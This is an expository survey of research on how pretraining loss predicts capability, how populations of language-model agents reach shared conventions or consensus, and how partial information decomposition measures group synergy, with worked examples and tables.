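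The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

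This comes close to a counterfactual test, because pretraining stayed roughly constant while the later training changed. The later training made a large difference, but that doesn't refute Pachocki's view that such training harnesses what pretraining supplied, since both stages may be necessary. Pachocki also proposed combining loss with other measurements, so the example of GPT-4.5 counts only against using loss by itself. Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

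Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, although almost three years separate them. He attributes OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025 almost entirely to training done after pretraining. Anyone who had used loss to forecast abilities would therefore have expected very little of that progress.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, getting from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years. Loss can be a smooth function of compute and still be hard to predict from year to year, because developers also find better ways to train.

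Broad capability indices did not show the same break. This is the reverse of the puzzle from 2022, when loss improved smoothly and test scores jumped. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Perplexity would miss such differences because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, not what it achieves by writing out its reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend in OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons between older and newer models.

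## Agents that settle on a shared name: interaction or memory of the training data

When copies of a model interact repeatedly, they can come to agree on something nobody told them to choose, such as a name. Researchers disagree over whether the agreement comes from the interaction or from the models' training data, which contains plenty of writing about how groups reach agreement.

The standard experiment is the naming game, which researchers have tried with robots, simple programs and people. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, describes the simplest version. A group of agents has to settle on a name for an object. Each agent keeps a list of names, which is empty at first. In every round, chance picks a speaker and a hearer, and they follow three rules:

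- The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
- If the name is not on the hearer's list, the hearer adds it.
- If the name is already on the hearer's list, both agents delete all their other names.

Here is a game with four agents. The last four columns give each agent's list after the round.

| Round | Speaker and hearer | Name | Ann | Bob | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
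| 1 | Ann to Bob | dax (new) | dax | dax | – | – |
| 2 | Cal to Dee | wug (new) | dax | dax | wug | wug |
| 3 | Bob to Cal | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax | wug |
| 4 | Cal to Dee | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax | wug, dax |
| 5 | Dee to Cal | dax | dax | dax | dax | dax |

In round 4, Cal could just as easily have said "wug". Cal would then have deleted "dax", leaving the group split two against two.

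The rules treat all names alike, so nobody can predict which one will win. But the game always ends in consensus, and the number of rounds it takes grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of agents. Doubling the group multiplies the rounds by about 2.8.

### Twenty-four copies of one model

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced these simple agents with language models. Most of their groups had 24 agents, all running on the same model: Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 from Meta, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

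The prompt described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", explained the scoring, and gave each player the goal of maximising its own total. It listed what had happened in the agent's last five rounds and asked which letter Player 1 should pick. It did not mention the larger group or the changing partners, and no player got points for agreement across the group. The researchers also shuffled the list of letters each time so that an agent couldn't favour the first one.

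All four models reached a consensus. At first several letters were about equally popular, and then one quickly took over. Every model except Llama 2, the oldest, had a shared letter by population round 15. (If a population round is as many pairings as there are agents, as in the group's later work, this would be about 360 pairings.) Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also agreed.

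When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A. A single agent with no history also overwhelmingly picks A, so this agreement comes mostly from the model's default rather than from interaction. The ten-letter list did not include A.

### A bias that single agents did not show

The researchers then reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. They asked single agents with no history to choose thousands of times, and compared those choices with the letter 40 groups settled on.

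| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

Single agents chose between the names almost evenly, with Llama 3 leaning very slightly towards Q, but every Llama 3 group chose M. The researchers call this collective bias. The evidence for Claude is weak, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the Llama models' results.

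Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by looking at an agent's first three choices. The first choice was split almost evenly between the two letters. In the second, the agent nearly always repeated its letter after a match (99.4 percent of the time) and switched after a mismatch (97.3 percent), which still left the letters about even. The bias appeared in the third choice. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, played M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters exchanged, an unbiased agent would play Q 85 percent of the time, but Llama 3.1 did so only 45 percent of the time.

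An agent on its own had no bias when its history was empty, but the researchers could find the lopsided responses by giving it a made-up history. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that the agents had no bias alone. Interaction was needed to put agents into the situations where the bias shows, and then to make it grow, because each extra M makes the next agent more likely to meet one.

The bias also appeared with random six-character strings in place of Q and M, and with two rewritten prompts. A version of Llama 3.1 that had not been further trained to follow requests showed it by the second choice. The strength of the bias depends on the names. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24.

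### Overturning a convention

To test how stable a group's choice of letter is, the researchers filled every agent's history with successful rounds on one letter. They then replaced some agents with committed ones, which always played the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that would make all the other agents switch.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | To overturn Q |
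|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a shared name ranges from 2 percent (one agent in 48) to 67 percent. Experiments with people had pointed to about 25 percent. For the three Llama models, M was harder to overturn than Q, as expected from the letters their groups had settled on. Llama 3.1 groups switched from Q to M without any committed agents, even though every round the agents could remember had been a success with Q.

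### The objection that the models know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The simpler one concerns a rule they found in the simulation's code, which makes agents delete their other names after a match. They argued that this rule mechanically favours whichever name matched last. If so, it would be trivial that the models keep picking that name.

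Their main objection was data leakage, which means that the test, or something very like it, was already in the model's training data. The naming game has a large scientific literature, so a model that recognises the game may produce consensus because its training data describes that outcome. Researchers would see the same result whether the consensus came from interaction or from memory of the training data.

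To find out whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave its description to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 identified a coordination game, recommended repeating the successful choice, and predicted rapid convergence to a single action. Most models identified the game and the best move, and many, though fewer, predicted the convergence.

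Disguising the names, as Ashery and colleagues did with random strings, doesn't help much because a model can still recognise the game's structure. Barrie and Törnberg thought a convincing test would need either a game no model had seen or strict control of the training data. They also noted that people have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

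### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues defended the deletion rule as a standard part of the naming game, but their own data provide a better answer. The histories they tabulated for Llama 3.1 keep a failed round even after a later success, so the rival name is still in the text the model receives. In their 2026 follow-up, the rules delete only the oldest round, and only when the memory is full, yet most groups still converge. The tilt towards the last match is real, but the model's own choices are enough to produce it.

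On data leakage, they made four main points.

The models had answered the question about global convergence as if it concerned two players. Ashery and colleagues asked several models directly, five times each, whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, and the models always answered that there was one opponent. A model reciting the naming-game literature would probably have mentioned a population, because most of that literature is about populations.

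GPT-4.1's recommended strategy, in which rational players "lock in" to their first successful choice, would also prevent consensus if agents followed it strictly. If Ann and Bob match on "dax", Cal and Dee match on "wug", and all four lock in, the group stays divided for ever, because consensus requires some agents to give up a name that has worked for them.

Committed minorities could overturn a consensus, which should not happen if the models were following a script that ends in lasting agreement. Llama 3.1 groups also abandoned Q without any outside pressure, while the other models' groups kept it.

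### What recall could and could not explain

The minority experiments rule out a fixed script but not a recalled strategy, because a model that had learned from its training data to match its partners' recent choices would also give way to a stubborn minority. The argument about locking in shows that the models didn't strictly follow the advice GPT-4.1 gave, but a model may state one strategy when asked and use another when it plays. The switch from Q to M is better evidence than either, because an agent that remembers five successes with Q and recalls the textbook advice should play Q again.

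The collective bias is even harder to explain as recall of research. In naming-game theory, equivalent names are equally likely to win, and there was no published result for a model to recall that predicted M would beat Q.

A simpler argument, which neither side makes, is that the fact that groups converge is not enough for an agent to predict *which* letter the others will choose. If 24 agents picked evenly among ten letters without any contact, they would all pick the same one about once in 10²³ attempts. They have to get information about the choice from each other, and they can do so only through the history of their rounds. Recall of the training data may explain why each agent copies its partners, but the agents still have to copy each other to agree. The letter A is the exception, because the agents shared a strong preference for it from the start.

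Much of the disagreement is about what "spontaneous" should mean. Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from purely local incentives without any central institution. Agents that already know about conventions can meet that definition. Barrie and Törnberg want evidence that the models organise themselves as people do, rather than merely reproducing descriptions of people in their training data. The experiment supports the claim about local incentives but provides very little evidence about whether the models organise themselves as people do.

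Nobody outside the companies that train these models can currently test where the copying comes from. An agent might work out from the points in the prompt that it should copy, or it might have learned to copy from descriptions of coordination games, and its choices would look the same either way. The natural test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes text about such games, but outsiders can't do this for Llama or Claude, whose training data is closed. Even with the data, it would be hard to know what to remove, since ordinary stories about two people trying to meet also teach coordination. Similarly, Ashery and colleagues concede that a model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally, and that it is difficult to test conclusively whether it does.

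### Predicting a group from one agent

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's habits, whatever their source, are enough to predict the group's behaviour. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and a Qwen model) and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded.

An agent that remembers five rounds of a two-word game can be in 1,365 different states, including the shorter histories from the early rounds. For each state, the researchers measured the probability that the model would choose each word. They could then simulate large groups by drawing choices from these probabilities, without calling the model each time. In checks, these simulations closely matched groups run with real model calls.

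An agent's first choice was a poor predictor of the group's. Groups of 24 sometimes amplified the individual preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference where single agents were neutral. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". In the simple naming game, groups can only amplify a bias that individual agents already have. As far as the researchers know, nobody had seen the other two effects in standard versions of the game.

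Group size mattered too. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with the number of agents:

| Agents | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in a large group the luck averages out and the small bias in the agents' responses determines the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of at least six reversed this preference.

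For very large groups, the researchers replaced the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term subtracts agents from state k as they play another round. The sum adds the agents that arrive in state k. In the sum, x_i x_j is how often an agent in state i meets one in state j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the meeting leaves the first agent in state k. All the probabilities come from the table for a single agent.

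The equation matches the behaviour of the large simulated groups. In most cases, either consensus on the favoured word is the only stable outcome, or consensus on either word is stable and the starting conditions lead to the favoured one. Large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more" never settle, and the equation accounts for this too, because neither consensus is stable.

The averages that failed for Conway's Game of Life work here because any agent can meet any other, so averaging loses no information about neighbourhoods. The amount of calculation also no longer grows with the number of agents. One can therefore predict the outcome in a large group from individual tendencies, if they are measured in all 1,365 states and not only in the empty one. For small groups, the table gives only probabilities.

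Most real systems are not so well mixed. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that when agents can meet only their neighbours in a network, the best-connected ones coordinate first and the consensus spreads from them. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) examines network shape and memory length together, and reports that some combinations can leave a group fragmented.

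### A thousand agents

Another experiment, widely reported in August 2026, seems to show the opposite effect of size. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) described it in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a preprint that later appeared in *Science Advances*. They dropped the points, memory and pairs. Each agent held one of two opinions, named "k" and "z". The program picked one agent at a time, gave it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt contained no instruction to agree, although it called the others "your friends". The researchers kept swapping the two labels to cancel any preference for a letter. When the labels were "yes" and "no", the preference for "yes" was too strong for swapping to cancel.

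Nearly all of the ten models they tested followed one formula. Let m be the lead of one opinion, as a share of the group, so that a split of 60 to 40 gives m = 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses the leading opinion is

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The number β is the "majority force". With β = 1 and a 60–40 split, the agent joins the majority 60 percent of the time, which reproduces the split. With β = 3, it joins the majority 77 percent of the time, and the lead grows. The same formula describes how atoms align in a simple model of a magnet.

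A force β above 1 creates a majority but not necessarily unanimity. Even when everyone agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, about N × e^(−2β) therefore dissent at any time, and that number is below one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. For 1,000 agents, β has to exceed about 3.5.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each of these had a group size beyond which full agreement was practically unattainable. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. β for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The timing result for GPT-4 Turbo at that size comes from a single run.

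Larger groups made the naming game more predictable, but they made agreement harder in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment. One reason is that the two experiments change different things when they add agents. In the naming game, an agent's prompt contains five rounds however large the group is. In the other experiment, the prompt lists every other agent, so a group of 1,000 means a prompt with 999 entries. The researchers found no major loss of accuracy when models only had to count such lists, which suggests that the models can read them. Still, adding agents in this experiment also changes the instructions.

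The data-leakage objection is weaker here because the prompt describes no game. But the result is also less surprising, because agents that see the whole group and tend to copy the majority will usually end up agreeing. The copying is a model default, which one could measure by giving a single agent an invented list. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient", not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

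Agents can fail to reach even a simple agreement when they have to negotiate it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents exchanged messages to settle on a number, with no reason to prefer any particular one. Agreement was unreliable even when no agent was trying to disrupt it, and became less reliable in larger groups. Most failures were discussions that stalled or timed out. So whether models "can coordinate" depends heavily on the procedure people give them.

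### Changing what a neighbour says

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, used a counterfactual test to measure how much one agent influences another. Each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 100. Yang changed the opinion a neighbour stated, kept everything else the same, and recorded the agent's new opinion. The *coupling gain* is the slope of the agent's new opinion against the neighbour's stated opinion. If moving the neighbour from 20 to 80 moves the agent from 50 to 65, the gain is 15/60, or 0.25. A gain of 0 means the agent ignores its neighbour, and a gain of 1 means it adopts the neighbour's opinion completely.

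Among five recent models, the gain ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and rewording the prompt hardly changed it. But an impersonal number moved the agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did (0.50 against 0.47 for DeepSeek in this comparison). The gain therefore measures how far a model shifts towards a piece of evidence, and that shift may not be specifically social.

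Yang put six agents at a time into discussions in ordinary language. Groups of DeepSeek agents stayed divided, although one would expect them to agree most easily, while groups of Claude and GPT-5.5, the models with the two lowest gains, converged. A better predictor was how far an agent moves when it faces a written discussion by several others who disagree with it. Across sixteen models, those that moved further in this test tended to form groups that ended closer together (a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread). The groups had only six to ten members and talked for a few rounds, so the finding needs larger tests, but it fits what Flint and colleagues found about first choices. A measurement of one agent can predict the group's behaviour if it puts the agent in the situation that the group will create, but otherwise it can mislead badly.

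Yang also proposed a test of whether a consensus comes from interaction or from the model's training, in which many groups start with different average opinions. If a group's final average varies with its initial one, the agents are combining their opinions, but if every group finishes with the same average, the consensus comes from training.

On debatable subjects such as remote work, the four models tested finished close to where they had started. On whether the Earth is flat, Claude groups fell to near zero from any starting point, while Gemini groups averaged their starting opinions. Since an opinion can't go below zero, Yang also used factual questions with answers in the middle of the scale, such as what share of the Earth's surface is water. Qwen groups moved to the same figure whether they started at 15 or at 90. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting average, even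 when it was far from the truth.

Ashery and colleagues had in effect already run Yang's test on the naming game, by starting some groups with a consensus on Q and others on M. Groups of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude kept the letter they started with, so their history mattered. Llama 3.1 groups finished on M from either start. Ashery and colleagues offered that switch from Q to M as evidence against recall, and it does count against recall of the textbook strategy. But by Yang's test, it is also the case in which the final letter depended least on the interaction and most on the model's own bias.

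## Groups guessing a number: measuring what the whole adds

Agents in the naming game succeed by copying one another, but in other tasks a group fails if its members all do the same thing. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of language models such a task and measured synergy, the information available from several members together but not from them separately. The measure comes from a method for sorting information by where it is available.

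### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has one bit of uncertainty. The information that X gives about Y is the uncertainty about Y minus the average uncertainty left after someone learns X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values of Y.

When there are two sources, A and B, Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information they give about an outcome into three kinds:

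- *unique* information, which one source gives and the other doesn't
- *redundant* information, which either source gives by itself
- *synergistic* information, which only the two together give

*Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a pair of eyes. If you close one eye, you can still see colour, so that information is redundant, but you lose stereoscopic depth, which is synergistic.

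The method, partial information decomposition, requires the amounts to add up as follows:

```
A alone       = redundant + unique to A
B alone       = redundant + unique to B
A and B       = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic
```

Suppose A and B are fair coins, and the outcome is whether they differ.

| Coin A | Coin B | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | no |
| heads | tails | yes |
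| tails | heads | yes |
| tails | tails | no |

If you know only that A is heads, "yes" and "no" are still equally likely, so A alone gives 0 bits, and so does B alone. Knowing both tells you the answer, which gives 1 bit. The first two lines of the equations are therefore zero, and the whole bit is synergistic.

Now suppose the outcome is a single coin toss, and A and B are both copies of it. Each gives 1 bit alone, and the two together still give only 1 bit. The equations then imply that this bit is entirely redundant information.

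### The guessing game

Riedl borrowed the task from research on human groups. Each of ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many others are playing.

Suppose the target is 203. If all ten agents guess 20, the sum is 200, which is too low. If they all move up to 21, the sum is 210, which is too high. Agents that follow the same strategy will go back and forth forever. To win, the group needs something like seven agents guessing 20 and three guessing 21, but no agent can see which number it should guess. According to Riedl, people reliably solve the task by falling into specialised roles.

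The agents received one of three prompts:

| Condition | Contents of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | The rules, the agent's past guesses and their results, and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range |
| Personas | The same, plus a paragraph about a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who is fond of classical music |
| Personas and thinking about others | The same as for personas, plus an instruction to think about what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adapt so as to "complement the group" |

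Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each condition, 600 in all. Riedl also ran about 100 groups per condition with each of four other models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3.

### Does the group predict itself better than its members do?

One of Riedl's tests for synergy is the "practical criterion", which comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. It starts with some quantity V that describes the whole group. Riedl used the group's error, the sum of the guesses minus the target. The score is

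Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(member k now; V next)

The first term measures how well the group's state predicts its own next state. The formula then subtracts how well each member's state predicts that same next state of the group. If the result is positive, the group's state carries predictive information that no member has alone.

A negative result is inconclusive because the sum subtracts redundant information once for every member that has it. Imagine ten coins that someone tosses again every round, where the number of heads must stay even if it was even and odd if it was odd. Compare them with ten coins that all show the same side and never change.

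| Group | V predicts about itself | Members' predictions, added up | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the evenness of the number of heads persists | 1 bit | 0 bits | +1 |
| Ten identical coins that never change | 1 bit | 10 bits | −9 |
| Each member has one coin of each kind | 2 bits | 10 bits | −8 |

The last group contains as much synergy as the first, but the redundancy hides it. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) works through the same over-subtraction for three sources and proposes corrections. Rosas and colleagues found a case of it in a simulation of flocking birds. When the birds only weakly avoided each other, the flock's centre moved very predictably, but the score was negative because that movement could also be predicted from the individual birds.

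### Shuffled comparisons

Using too little data risks the opposite error, finding synergy that isn't there. Suppose two unrelated coins both land heads, then both land tails. A calculation from those two tosses gives one bit of shared information, though the true figure is zero.

Riedl therefore compared each game with scrambled copies of itself. One method swaps the guesses among agents within a round, which keeps the sum the same but destroys any consistent roles. Another cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and shuffles the blocks, which breaks most of the connection between one moment and the next. The corrected score is the real score minus the median score of the scrambled copies, usually 200 of them.

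Shuffling rearranges guesses that agents have already made, so it can't show what they would have guessed in response to different feedback. Riedl also used a more demanding baseline, a simulated agent that mechanically guesses midpoints. A group of ten such agents can win only when the target is divisible by ten. Subtracting their behaviour from that of the real agents removes whatever comes from simply following the feedback.

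### What the prompts changed

Corrected scores on the practical criterion were above zero in all three conditions, though the median excess was small (0.07 bits after Riedl removed steady trends over time). Only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed at the 5 percent significance level, fewer than would be expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from pooling hundreds of groups, and it can't identify any particular group as showing synergy.

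A test on pairs of agents measured how much synergistic information two agents' current guesses carry about the next guesses of both. Synergy was significant in 37 percent of plain groups and 44 percent of persona groups, but in only 18 percent of the groups told to think about others, even though theirs was the prompt that called for complementary behaviour.

The order reversed when Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and used the mechanical searchers as the baseline. Only the groups thinking about others passed (p = 0.025). With three bins and the simpler correction for time trends, those groups were the only ones to fail (p = 0.991). Riedl prefers the mechanical baseline because it separates coordination from merely following feedback. I agree with that choice, but the result is fragile because it depends so much on the baseline.

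The result for stability is much clearer. Riedl measured how well the current guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error. In the plain and persona conditions, their predictive power was indistinguishable from zero. It rose sharply when agents were instructed to think about others (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴). However, the guesses of all three agents predicted the error hardly any better than those of the best two. Riedl concludes that the stability came from pairs of agents aligning with the common feedback, which makes the group robust but its information largely redundant. The instruction to think about others also produced the most groups whose members differed consistently from each other, for instance because some regularly guessed lower.

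None of this made GPT-4.1 groups significantly better at the game. The other models' success rates were:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

For three of the four, groups won less often when the instruction to think about others was added to the personas. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning in circles. One had been told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, and it kept rereading the rules instead of concluding that the other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl reduced the problem by adding a line to Qwen3's prompts that told agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating.

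Among the GPT-4.1 groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both tended to do better (p = 0.014). Riedl measured both over only the first ten rounds, because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop coordination. The third prompt increased success through synergy by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that just reaches zero.

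Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so there is good evidence that their wording caused the differences in stability and roles. (Wording also has large effects on agents that set prices.) The experiment doesn't show which words mattered, because the third prompt introduced several ideas at once. It also didn't test the instruction to think about others without personas, so it can't show whether the effect of one depends on the other, as it does with the lamp's switches.

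### Should every claim of emergence have to show synergy?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed a general standard in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for interactions between parts of a network, for teams of agents that beat single agents, and for a person and an AI who do better together than either does alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that without a common definition, nobody can compare these claims or even properly dispute them. They would call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

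They show how the standard would apply at each of these scales. Inside language models, for example, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that pairs of attention heads are most synergistic in the middle layers. For people working with an AI, they cite an experiment in which users improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so the users can't simply have been copying its answers.

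Their strongest point is that a group's success doesn't reveal how its members contributed. Ten agents might succeed because one of them is excellent, because they all have the same good idea, or because each supplies something different. These possibilities correspond to unique, redundant and synergistic information, and a score for the whole group can't distinguish them. They respond to the objection that simpler measures would do by saying that they only want to clarify which kind of information each of those measures picks up, not replace them.

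### Definitions of redundancy disagree

The two coin examples were easy because the equations had only one solution without negative amounts. Usually they have many, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Choosing among them requires one more definition, normally of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several that conflict.

In one example, an answer has two independent steps, each right half the time, and counts as correct only if both are right. Together, the steps give 0.811 bits of information about whether the answer is correct, and each alone gives 0.311. From the equations, the synergy must be 0.189 bits plus whatever the redundancy is.

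| Definition | Synergy |
|---|---|
| Independent steps share no redundancy | 0.189 bits |
| Synergy is what one can learn about the outcome from a message that reveals neither step | 0.311 bits |
| Redundancy is the smaller of the two separate amounts | 0.5 bits |

The steps in this example are independent, and the synergy comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. If the score recorded each step separately, each step would supply its own bit, and on a sensible definition there would be no synergy. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore create synergy, just as it can create a sudden jump in ability. This bears on Riedl and Rosas's claim that their standard, unlike the "emergent abilities" of larger models, doesn't depend on how one scores performance.

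Not every definition gives a sensible result in this last case. Under the rule of the smaller amount, two independent coins have 1 bit of redundancy about the complete list of how both landed, so the equations must also give 1 bit of synergy. Riedl's test on pairs has this form, because its outcome is the complete list of both agents' next guesses. Two agents that never interacted and only repeated themselves could score a full bit of synergy under both this rule and the Williams and Beer rule that Riedl mainly used. Shuffling blocks of rounds doesn't fully correct for this, because it also breaks up each agent's habit of repeating itself. This is another reason to trust the mechanical baseline more than the shuffles.

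*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025) gives a formula for two sources that avoids the problem and meets all the usual requirements. It also proves that no such repair is possible for larger systems within the standard framework. In a known case with three sources, the pieces add up to more than the total, and with more than three, no standard decomposition can be consistent for every subset of the sources. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, had responded to these difficulties by dropping one of the rules for how the pieces must add up.

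Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition of synergy is best in every case. They recommend choosing one, explaining why, and checking the result with another. Researchers using the practical criterion don't have to choose a definition, because a positive score implies synergy under any definition that meets a few basic conditions, but they still have to choose V.

### Too many pieces

Even with an agreed definition, the full calculation soon becomes impossible as sources are added. Two sources give 4 pieces of information, but three give 18, because with more sources there are also mixtures, such as information available either from A alone or from B and C together. Four sources give 166 pieces, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit below six sources.

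These counts follow the Dedekind numbers. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that mathematicians know these numbers only up to the ninth. So nobody knows how many pieces a full decomposition would have for Riedl's groups of ten agents. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) gives a faster way to compute the pieces, but no method can list them one by one for ten agents.

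Researchers therefore look at pairs or triples and summarise the results, as Riedl did. This can miss synergy in larger combinations. For example, if the outcome is whether three coins show an even number of heads, any two of the coins give no information about it, so a test restricted to pairs would detect no synergy.

### Synergy that somebody wrote down

A programmer can write one line of code that compares two coins and outputs 1 if they differ. The output carries one bit of synergy about the coins, the maximum for two coins and a yes-or-no outcome. Yet the behaviour is explicit in the instruction, and anyone can predict it without running the program.

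Conway's Game of Life also passes the test. Rosas and colleagues placed two small self-sustaining patterns facing each other on a 15-by-15 grid, ran the rule for 1,000 steps, and used V to record which types of pattern were present. The score was 0.58 bits. Conway wrote nothing about such patterns into the rule, whereas the programmer asked for the comparison that the code performs. Both get a positive score because synergy measures whether an outcome depends on several components jointly, not whether someone specified it.

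Rosas and colleagues say their theory concerns predictive power, not whether one can explain or deduce the behaviour. They also say it is unrelated to strong emergence in Chalmers's sense and doesn't fit the usual definitions of weak emergence.

The standard can also exclude behaviour that nobody specified, such as the convention reached in the naming game. Once the group has settled on a letter, each agent's letter reveals every other agent's, so the information is redundant. There may have been synergy while the agents were converging, but the settled convention would show none.

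The amount of synergy also depends on what one counts as a part. Suppose we describe the two coins by A and by whether B matches A, instead of by A and B. The system is the same, but the second part alone now settles whether the coins differ, so that bit counts as unique information instead of synergy. Mediano and colleagues regard this as a feature, since a theory about wholes and parts ought to give a different result when the parts change. The parts are fairly obvious in a group of agents, but inside a language model they could be neurons, attention heads or layers.

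In Riedl's third condition, the prompt asked the agents to complement the group, so complementary behaviour was part of the instructions. Nobody specified which agents would guess high and which low, much as nobody wrote the guest list in Smallville. The measurements show that with this prompt the group became more stable and its members more distinct, while the evidence for extra synergy stayed mixed.

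### Subtracting what agents do alone

Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, take a different approach, which extends a proposal that Kubik made in 2003. Instead of measuring information, they list states. They describe each agent as a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols, and all the agents write on a shared tape. They run the system until it returns to an earlier state, and collect every state it passed through. Then they run each agent alone, and combine the agents' separate states in every possible way. The emergent states are those that occur when the agents run together and that no combination of the separate runs contains:

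emergent states = states of the whole − combined states of the separate agents

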